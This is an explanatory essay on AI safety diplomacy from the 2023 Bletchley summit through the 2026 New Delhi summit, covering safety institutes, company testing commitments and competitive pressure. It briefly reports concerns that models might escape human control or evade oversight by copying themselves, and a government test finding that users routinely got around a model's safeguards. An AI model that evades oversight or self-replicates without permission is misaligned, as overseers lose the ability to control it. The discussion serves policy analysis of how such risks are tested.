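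But Britain was also competing for influence and investment by offering to organise safety talks. In the same press release, the government ranked the country third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and said that leaving the European Union allowed it to act faster. It also said that the AI industry contributed £3.7 billion to the economy, and that the American company Palantir would put its European headquarters for AI development in Britain. Five days later Sunak told a technology conference that he wanted to make Britain the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. According to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), he was presenting the country as a possible base for a global regulator.

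The government now took the risks of AI more seriously, but it largely kept to the white paper's view that new rules were premature. The summit let Sunak respond to the warnings without giving up that view. In the House of Lords on 24 July, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said that existing regulators would be left with "toothless exhortation" and that no regulator would oversee the development of AI. In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

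This is a reasonable argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against requiring companies to submit their most powerful models for testing, because testing would help the government understand them. In the same speech, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but he let them decide whether to submit their models.

### The taskforce turns to safety

The government had created the Foundation Model Taskforce mainly to help Britain build and adopt AI. In June Sunak appointed Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and, in an April Financial Times article, had called on developers to slow "the race to God-like AI". In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce recruited researchers from universities and companies to test models for dangerous abilities, and Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic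 intelligence agency, joined its advisory board.

The government needed access to the models to test them. In his speech on 12 June, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" for research and safety. According to TIME, the government had negotiated those words without settling what they meant. The government then asked for the models' weights (their trained parameters), which would have let officials examine a model on their own computers without the developer being able to watch.

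The companies refused to give Britain the weights because these were their most valuable property and other governments might then demand them too. British officials dropped the request after concluding that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface. They still worried that a company might watch the tests and adjust its model to pass, so the two sides agreed that the companies would not log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves.

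Clifford told MPs in November that the government was not asking for the weights "at this stage" because it did not need them. He may have been right that it did not need them, but he did not mention that it had already asked for them and failed to get them. The episode shows how little leverage Britain had over the three developers. Two were American companies, the third belonged to Google, and none had a legal duty to cooperate, so officials had to keep their goodwill.

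### The White House commitments

The United States also relied on persuasion. On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. The companies promised, among other things, to:

- test models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks
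- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- develop ways to tell users when AI had generated audio or images
- publish reports on their models' abilities and limitations.

Most of these promises covered only future models more powerful than existing ones such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so the companies did not have to withdraw or retest current products. Several were already doing some of what they promised. The White House set no penalties for breaking a promise and did not say how much testing was enough. Still, journalists and rival companies could hold the signatories to their promises, and the government obtained them far faster than Congress could have passed a law.

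Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, made similar commitments in September. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had by then formed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to promote safety research. The British government used the original seven companies as the core of its list of developers for the summit's second day. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the seven had made their commitments just before the summit, but they had made them more than three months earlier.

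### Why the summit was held in 2023

In August the UK government announced the summit's date and place in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*. British codebreakers, including Alan Turing, had worked at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. The November date gave the government less than five months from the June announcement to win over other governments and draft an agreement.

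Clifford explained the hurry to MPs on 8 November. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million, and he expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 that had received 10 to 100 times as much investment, or $600 million to $6 billion each. More investment generally produced more capable models, but nobody could say in advance what a particular model would be able to do. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger model will improve at guessing the next word, but they can predict much less reliably when that improvement will let the model plan a cyberattack. Clifford called the summer of 2023 "the calm before the storm" because companies would probably make the new models widely available.

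He also expected competition to weaken the companies' own testing. He argued that OpenAI had been able to spend six months testing GPT-4 because no other significant company then offered a chatbot built on a large language model. Each month spent testing OpenAI's next model would delay its use by customers, so the commercial pressure to release it early would be very large. By this argument, the corporate race was one reason for governments to talk.

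Clifford was defending the summit a week after it ended, and describing a decision made before he joined the government in August. But a PoliticsHome article published before the summit had already given the powerful systems expected in 2024 as a reason for urgency. His spending forecast was too high for that year, at least for the models with public estimates. Stanford's AI Index put the training cost of Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest models released in 2024, at about $170 million, less than three times his figure for GPT-4. The case for acting before the next models arrived did not depend on exactly how much spending rose, though a smaller increase would have left governments more time.

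ChatGPT's launch alone cannot explain Britain's change of position. Google reorganised within about three weeks of the launch, but Sunak took more than six months to announce the summit. When the government published its white paper, ChatGPT had been available for four months, GPT-4 for two weeks, and the pause letter for one week. Officials had probably written most of the white paper before GPT-4 came out, so it may have lagged behind ministers' views. Ministers still chose to publish it with its main conclusion unchanged.

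Hinton's resignation, the Hiroshima meeting, the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement came between the white paper and the summit announcement. The Downing Street meeting is the most likely immediate cause of the announcement, which followed two weeks later, and Sunak credits it. He was already considering the issue when the extinction statement appeared, but the statement gave him a public reason to act and made a summit easier to explain to other governments. The government had wanted to make Britain an "AI superpower" since 2021 without calling a summit, so that ambition probably affected the form of his response more than its timing.

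Governments took the developers' warnings seriously largely because of ChatGPT. Researchers had warned about catastrophic risks for years, and DeepMind had been in London since 2010, but no prime minister had called a summit. By May 2023 Sunak and his voters had seen what a chatbot could do, and the companies were visibly hurrying to release better ones. GPT-4 might have had a similar effect without ChatGPT, since OpenAI had considered launching its assistant with that model in March 2023. In that case governments would probably have heard much the same warnings a few months later.

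## The Bletchley summit and the first safety institutes

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They agreed a declaration on AI risk, a plan for a scientific report, an arrangement for testing new models, and two more summits. None of this was legally binding, and the written terms of the testing arrangement were much weaker than the prime minister's account of them.

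### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments agreed the declaration on the first day. Accounts differ on how many took part, but the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. Counts of 29 may come from the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), a statement issued a day later that also lists Mexico. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. The figure of 30 refers to the scientific report's advisory panel, which the UK government says had members from 30 countries.

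The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, plus specialised systems that could do similar harm. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the definition had been contentious beforehand. Because it depends on what the most advanced models can do, a model can no longer count as frontier AI without having become safer. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They did not mention extinction, the subject of the statement that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed in May.

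The governments promised little. They resolved to cooperate more, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop their own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". They encouraged developers to be open about how they measured and reduced dangers. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was a communiqué and created no formal obligations. A government could therefore sign it without changing any law, which helps explain how Britain got the United States, China and the EU to agree on a text in less than five months.

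Clifford also said that in the summer the organisers would have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. The summit succeeded by that standard, but the standard was low and he was assessing his own work. The declaration did establish that Washington and Beijing both officially regarded frontier AI as dangerous, so neither could easily dismiss the subject afterwards as a Western or a Chinese invention.

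### The scientific report and two more summits

The countries also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the abilities and risks of frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. Britain would provide the secretariat, a group of academics would write the report, and a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them. The plan was based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Bengio's team would likewise summarise existing research and would not recommend policies. Leaving out recommendations made the report easier for governments with very different policies to support, but it also meant that they could accept its findings without acting on them.

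One MP asked Clifford whether a report that 28 countries had to agree on would immediately be out of date. He replied that this was the reason for holding the next summit after six months instead of a year. South Korea would co-host a small virtual meeting, and France would host the next in-person summit. Bengio's team met the first deadline, and the UK government published an interim version of the report in May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit.

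The promise of more summits was also a way to postpone disagreements. Several participants at Bletchley wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law eventually. Some suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before releasing them, and that these models should be presumed dangerous until then. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to limit how often a system could fail. The British chair recorded all of these as subjects for later meetings. But Clifford acknowledged that the hosts would choose the topics of their summits. South Korea and France had accepted the idea of a safety summit but were not obliged to keep to it.

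### China and the two tracks

On the second day, technology secretary Donelan chaired a meeting about the scientific report for ministers from all the countries, including China. Sunak chaired a separate meeting that day about testing, which was limited to companies and "like-minded" governments and did not include China.

Clifford told MPs that some press reports were wrong in suggesting China had refused to accept testing. He said the organisers had always planned a session for like-minded countries, and had added the ministerial meeting because the first day produced so much to discuss. He gave two reasons for leaving China out of the talks on testing. Chinese AI companies had no customers abroad and Western ones had none in China, so they were "in two separate universes". The tests would also be intrusive, so Britain wanted to arrange them with countries that shared its values and had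 long cooperated with it on security. He added that China already controlled its AI companies much more strictly than any Western country did, partly because it restricts speech.

The argument about customers was roughly right for chatbots, but it did not cover models that anyone can download. Alibaba had published the weights of a language model in August 2023, and people outside China could use it. Clifford told the committee that opponents of publishing powerful models say it cannot be undone. A person planning a cyberattack on Britain could also use a model sold only in China. The security argument is stronger, because a tester who looks for ways a model could help build a weapon may find some, and neither the British nor the American government would want to share those findings with the Chinese government.

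Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, defended the invitation to China by saying that a serious safety strategy had to begin with "all the world's leading AI powers". His government then left China out of the most practical part of the summit, which was probably the only way to include it at all. The United States had tightened its chip controls on 17 October, and the next day China had published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. Two weeks later both countries accepted the declaration. The two tracks let them discuss shared dangers without giving up any advantage, and Clifford hoped only that their testing standards might become more alike over time.

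### What the companies agreed to

Ten countries, the EU and nine companies took part in the testing arrangement. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and Musk's xAI. In the agreed text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, and acknowledged that testing should happen before and after release. The governments planned to build their own testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results where they safely could.

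No company promised in this text to give a specific model to a specific government by a set date. Each government would make sure that outsiders tested the models developed in its own country. Because eight of the nine companies were American, this wording gave the US government the main role, although governments could still protect their citizens from models developed elsewhere.

British officials described the arrangement in stronger terms. Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. He also said models would be monitored during training, according to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*. The agreed text did not include this monitoring, and the chair's summary listed it among ideas for later summits. The summary also recorded that companies had agreed to "support" independent testing of their next models. Clifford told MPs that the companies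 would work with governments before releasing those models, but admitted that any of them could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear which models governments would test under the agreement, or when. A company that later released a model without showing it to Britain would more clearly be going against Sunak's description of the agreement than against the agreement itself.

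### The corporate race as a reason for testing

Clifford gave MPs two reasons for governments to test models themselves. He said that private companies didn't have the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks needed to test for the worst uses. He also said that competition would now press them to release models early, whereas OpenAI had been able to test GPT-4 for six months without a serious rival. Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, also told the committee that relying on companies alone was a concern because of their "rush to market".

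Both men were speaking a week after the summit, but the UK government had already made the same argument in writing. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the new British institute's founding paper, promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". It also listed competition among the reasons why companies, governments and the public knew so little of what the others knew. This is direct evidence that officials used the race among companies to justify government action. It does not establish that the race was their main motive, since they could have made the national security argument even if OpenAI had no competitors.

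Clifford's account of GPT-4 was also slightly oversimplified. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those six months, apparently in a hurry because of the rumour about Anthropic, and it let Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing before the model's official launch. Competition was already affecting what OpenAI released and when, even if it did not cut short the main tests of GPT-4.

His forecast has held up better. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, where it had once given them months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may be true, and shorter tests are not always worse, but some of the testers thought the company had become less thorough and blamed competition.

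### How the British institute worked

Donelan opened the founding paper by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had shocked the United States into spending far more on science and space, so it was an odd comparison for a safety body. Donelan was making a point about surprise, as the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Her foreword is the plainest official statement connecting ChatGPT with the institute, although ministers had first set up the taskforce behind it largely to help British industry.

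The government turned the taskforce's research team into the AI Safety Institute and kept Ian Hogarth as chair. Donelan's department remained responsible for the taskforce's other work, which was finding public uses for AI and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. This only partly separated safety research from the "AI superpower" policy, because ministers still expected the institute to make Britain a global centre for safety research and to encourage people to adopt AI.

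An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The British institute planned to examine whether a model could help someone commit a cyberattack or build a weapon, what harm it might do to society, how easily users could defeat its safeguards, and whether it might escape human control. The institute was not a regulator, and it would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

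The British institute's money came from the taskforce's £100 million, which Mian said would cover that financial year and the next. The government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. Seven more countries had set up institutes by late 2025, but the British one was still the only one with good resources, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

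The institute also needed access to the models. The companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access", so the government had to ask them to extend the promise to the institute that succeeded it. Clifford told MPs that the two sides had settled on a general principle that testers should get a model in the same form as the public. For a chatbot, a chat window would be enough. If customers could fine-tune a model, meaning train it a little further on their own data, the institute should be able to do that too, because fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous. If a company planned to publish the weights, testers would need the full model.

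By this principle, Britain lost little when it dropped its request for the weights of the companies' private models. But anyone who stole such a model would not be limited to a chat window. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that some of the experiments needed for more confidence were possible only inside the companies. He said the institute would ask for weights again if it needed them.

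The companies' agreement not to log the tests stopped them from adjusting a model to pass. Clifford emphasised that it also kept them from using the institute's questions to train later models. The institute also kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation (techUK, 2024), and it would publish only part of its results.

The institute was still using the companies' computers, so its testers did not type in classified information. Irving said they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can give detailed laboratory advice about one can do so about the other. This is a reasonable way to test what a model knows, but a weaker test of whether its safeguards would stop a real attacker, since a developer may have trained the model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses in particular.

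In its first year the institute tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two people familiar with the Gemini test told TIME that it had found no significant new risks. In a joint test of a version of Claude, the British institute and its American counterpart found that users could routinely get around the safeguards. These results gave governments new information, but outsiders mostly could not tell whether a company had changed anything in response.

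### The American institute and Biden's order

The United States spent less than Britain and relied more on law. On 1 November, in London, Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. It would develop tests and guidance based on an existing government framework for managing AI risk. TIME reported that its budget was about a tenth of the British institute's. That figure compared £100 million over two financial years with roughly $10 million from Congress for one, so the yearly gap was probably smaller. It was still large, even though most of the frontier developers were American.

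Two days before Harris's announcement, on 30 October, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. An executive order directs the government's own departments and cannot create new legal powers, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested in April. Companies that trained, or planned to train, the most powerful models would have to tell the Commerce Department about:

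- their training activities and how they protected them from theft and sabotage
- who owned the model's weights and how the company secured them
- the results of their tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and size. Until officials set a more precise definition, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold the EU was discussing. Training GPT-3 had taken roughly one three-hundredth of the order's threshold, and probably no model in use at the time had reached it. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

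These duties had legal force, unlike anything agreed at Bletchley. In January 2024 the White House said it had begun using the act to require the reports. But companies only had to report the results of their own tests. They did not have to let officials test their models, and they could release a model whatever the results. The American institute also relied on voluntary agreements for access to models, and signed its first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. An executive order is easier to undo than a law, and President Trump revoked this one on his first day in office in January 2025.

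Britain and the United States were competing a little over who led on safety. Donelan said that Britain could build its institute faster because the taskforce already existed. The chair of the Commons committee replied that Harris had promised technical guidance for American regulators on matters such as discrimination and AI-generated content, while Britain had not decided whether its institute would do the same. Mian answered that Britain was "moving very quickly" on safety, by which he meant tests of frontier models. Britain was ahead in testing, and the United States was ahead in setting requirements for companies and government departments.

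### Whether the companies gave access

In spring 2024 the Center for AI Safety relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute their latest models for testing before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3 that March. An Anthropic co-founder told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He may have been right about the difficulty, because companies often finish a model only shortly before launch, and the institute was still building its tests.

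In May the Commons committee said it was concerned by the reports, which "if true" would undermine the institute's mission, according to Computer Weekly. The committee asked the government to name the models the institute had been unable to obtain. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the new Labour government replied that many details were commercially sensitive, and promised to give the institute a legal basis to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

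The organisers had never claimed that they could force a company to cooperate. Clifford told MPs that the companies were acting in good faith and were continuing work they had begun that summer. The record partly supports him, since OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the institute access to important models later in 2024 without any law requiring it. But a company could still decide which models to share, and the public might never learn about the others.

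A law would have reduced this dependence, but Donelan told a committee of the UK Parliament that she expected no AI bill in that session. Mian said that existing regulators had not shown that they lacked powers, but his answer did not address frontier testing, because no existing regulator was responsible for it. In 2025, the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the government would make pre-deployment testing compulsory. Her written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), repeated only that the government would bring forward AI legislation. A British law could have kept an untested model off the British market, but it could not have stopped an American company from training one or releasing it elsewhere.

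### Present harms and industry influence

Some civil society groups at the summit thought it focused on the wrong risks. According to Axios, they issued a statement asking governments to prioritize regulating "well established harms" that already affected people's rights and daily lives. Harris had made a similar argument in London, asking whether losing a health plan because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for the patient.

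The summit also addressed present risks. Mian told MPs that people had "massively oversold" the division between present and future risks, and Clifford pointed out that one of the institute's demonstrations at the summit had been about bias. In it, researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. The declaration also covers privacy, fairness and bias, and the institute's plans included work on harm to society.

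The criticism is more convincing when applied to British policy as a whole. The government put new money and staff into frontier testing, but left present harms to existing regulators without carefully checking that they could handle them. When the committee's chair asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) in the coming election, Mian did not know. Officials had created a voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms, but the chair said it had produced only six reports in more than a year.

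Other critics thought the largest companies had too much influence. Executives of medium-sized technology companies complained to Axios that only developers of the largest models could get in. Eight low- and middle-income countries took part, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, but the University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) called the Global South's representation outside governments "middling at best". Sunak ended the second day by interviewing Musk on stage in London, hours after Musk's company had joined the testing arrangement.

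Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He said the summit had placed extra scrutiny on very large companies and none on small ones, which could never afford to build such models. This is a good answer to the suspicion Andrew Ng had raised in May that the leading developers wanted rules to shut out competitors. The summit created no licence or legal duty that could shut anyone out.

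The companies could also benefit from having no rules at all, which Clifford's answer does not address. They helped shape a testing arrangement in which they kept their weights, made their own release decisions and faced no penalty for refusing access. The published documents do not show whether the companies argued for these terms or the government never seriously asked for more. Officials had already learned in the dispute over the weights that they needed to stay on good terms with the companies, and a government in that position may ask for less than it wants even without lobbying.

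## From Seoul to New Delhi: the summits turn from safety to growth, 2024 to February 2026

The testing arrangement at Bletchley named no models, dates or limits. When Britain and South Korea held the second AI summit in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024, they got developers to put more in writing. Over the next 21 months the summits grew much larger and focused less and less on safety, while the main testing bodies continued under new names.

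### Seoul and San Francisco, 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later. According to the UK government, each company agreed to publish a framework before the French summit in early 2025 explaining how it measured the risks of its most advanced models and which risks it considered "intolerable". A company that could not keep a risk below its own threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

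That last promise went well beyond anything in the Bletchley documents. But each company would choose its own thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them, and the governments set no penalty. When asked whether such promises were enough, the British technology department said the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

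The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither. The leaders' session continued the second day of the Bletchley summit, which had also left China out. China's absence from the ministerial statement is harder to explain, because Chinese officials attended in person and joined that day's discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

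The ministers were more specific about dangers than governments had been at Bletchley. They worried that a model might help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to determine when such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

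The turn towards growth had already begun in Seoul. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", and the ministers' statement had separate sections on innovation and inclusivity, with passages on small businesses, energy use and education. This was months before Donald Trump's election and DeepSeek's success, so neither can fully explain the change.

The leaders also agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. China was not a member. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) had listed Germany and Italy as members that September, but neither was a founding member.

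The American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone could download that model, so the institutes did not need Meta's cooperation. The exercise was mainly a trial of whether different teams could run the same tests and get comparable results. Members and their partners also committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content. Trump had won the American election two weeks earlier, after promising to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

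### DeepSeek and the change of government in Washington

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It scored close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek's app soon became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion.

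R1 fits the definition of a technology shock better than ChatGPT does, because it changed what Americans thought a rival country could build. Investors were also reacting to its low training cost. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, the model on which R1 was built. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, so it did not mean that a small company could match OpenAI for $6 million.

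R1 did not cause Trump's main decisions that month, though he called it a "wake-up call". The repeal was a campaign promise, and on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell, he signed his own order, which made American dominance in AI the official aim and set a 180-day deadline for an action plan.

DeepSeek probably mattered more to the arguments that followed. When the White House asked for ideas for the plan, OpenAI cited R1 as evidence that the American lead was narrow, and asked for relief from the many AI laws that states were considering. Less than two years earlier, Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency. DeepSeek's effect on export controls did not last. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, and in July said it would allow them again.

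Some other executives also became more enthusiastic about technology in public. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded the sentences of 14 texts that AI leaders published between 2017 and 2025. After ChatGPT's launch, the texts generally showed more faith in technology as the answer to social problems, and they became more polarised. Fourteen texts are too few to show when the change happened or whether government policy followed it.

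### Paris, February 2025

France called the third meeting the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. There, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Yoshua Bengio's team had finished the first full edition of the scientific report in January, but it got little attention at the summit. The governments did not agree on the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

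Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said he had come to talk about opportunity. He warned European governments that heavy regulation could kill the industry and cautioned them against working with authoritarian governments on AI.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about how global governance would work and did too little on national security. Vance's speech suggests that the United States was instead worried about too much governance. Some critics suspected that Britain was trying to please Washington, which Downing Street denied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" to deal with the speed of AI progress.

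Much of the change happened because Macron, as host, was free to choose the summit's topics and wanted investment for companies such as Mistral.

### The institutes get new names

Three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and other serious crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Most of its testing already concerned dangerous capabilities, but it gave up the kind of research on bias that officials had shown at Bletchley to answer critics.

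The American institute came closer to disappearing. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and its staff did not attend the Paris summit. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But he kept its voluntary agreements with developers, and the centre continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also received the new task of assessing foreign AI systems and looking for hidden weaknesses in them.

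Trump's government published the promised action plan on 23 July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. It contained more than 90 measures, mostly to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and sell American AI abroad. But it also asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China presented its own plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

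### Competition and safety testing

Reports of hurried testing began before DeepSeek's R1. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May, the month of the Seoul summit. OpenAI acknowledged the period was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. The Financial Times described similarly shortened testing in April 2025.

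In the same month OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stricter than the competitor's. Relaxing safety requirements in response to a competitor is close to the definition of racing, but a company that states the condition in advance is easier to hold to account than one that relaxes its rules quietly.

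Other companies delayed their documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. A company that publishes no model card may still have run the tests, but outsiders cannot check.

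On 1 December 2025, almost exactly three years after ChatGPT's launch, Altman told staff that OpenAI was in a "code red" of its own. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier and added it to its search engine the same day. According to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), Gemini had 650 million monthly users, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly ones. OpenAI was still well ahead in users, but it was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed to avoid looking as if it was falling behind.

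Altman reassigned staff to improve ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. He promised a new model the following week, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Goldman does not report that OpenAI dropped any safety check. The memo is clear evidence of competition, but much weaker evidence of racing than Google's 2023 decision to release Bard over its reviewers' objections.

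### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026. Bletchley had about 150 participants, whereas New Delhi had more than 500,000 visitors, according to Hindustan Times' *US, Russia, China among over 80 nations* (2026), and the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said it had brought in more than $250 billion in investment commitments for infrastructure. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) gives a headline figure of $200 billion. Both figures are for promised spending, some of which companies may have planned anyway.

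Eighty-six countries and two international organisations supported the summit's declaration when it came out on 21 February, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration, but one attendee quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said China's participation in the summit was "almost nonexistent" because it overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

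The United States and Britain had little reason to refuse this time. The declaration covers access to AI, skills, science, energy use and economic growth, and its passage on secure AI recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", according to the text in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026). That passage mentions nothing like the "catastrophic" harm that governments acknowledged at Bletchley. Its main practical result was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices that countries can choose to use. The New Indian Express' *88 nations endorse AI Impact Summit declaration in New Delhi* (2026) describes all the summit's initiatives as voluntary and non-binding.

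Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it did not establish any such governance. The larger number of countries was a gain for India, which wanted poorer countries to have more influence than they had at Bletchley. But it was a loss for safety diplomacy, since governments reached wider agreement mostly by dropping the subjects on which they disagreed.

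### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had at least published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and helped to develop the idea of these frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) accordingly counts eight companies that broke the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. Stelling and colleagues name only six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The difference seems to be IBM and Samsung, which published what METR (2025) called "similar documents".

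Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the commitments in each of the 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it. The weighted totals ran from 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

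Those scores are very low partly because the researchers held a young industry to a demanding standard. But they also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. The rankings are less reliable. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 21%, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave them 20% and 5% because it also considered what companies did outside their frameworks. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

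The table compares the main promises from Seoul, by companies and by governments, with what had happened by February 2026.

| Promise | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
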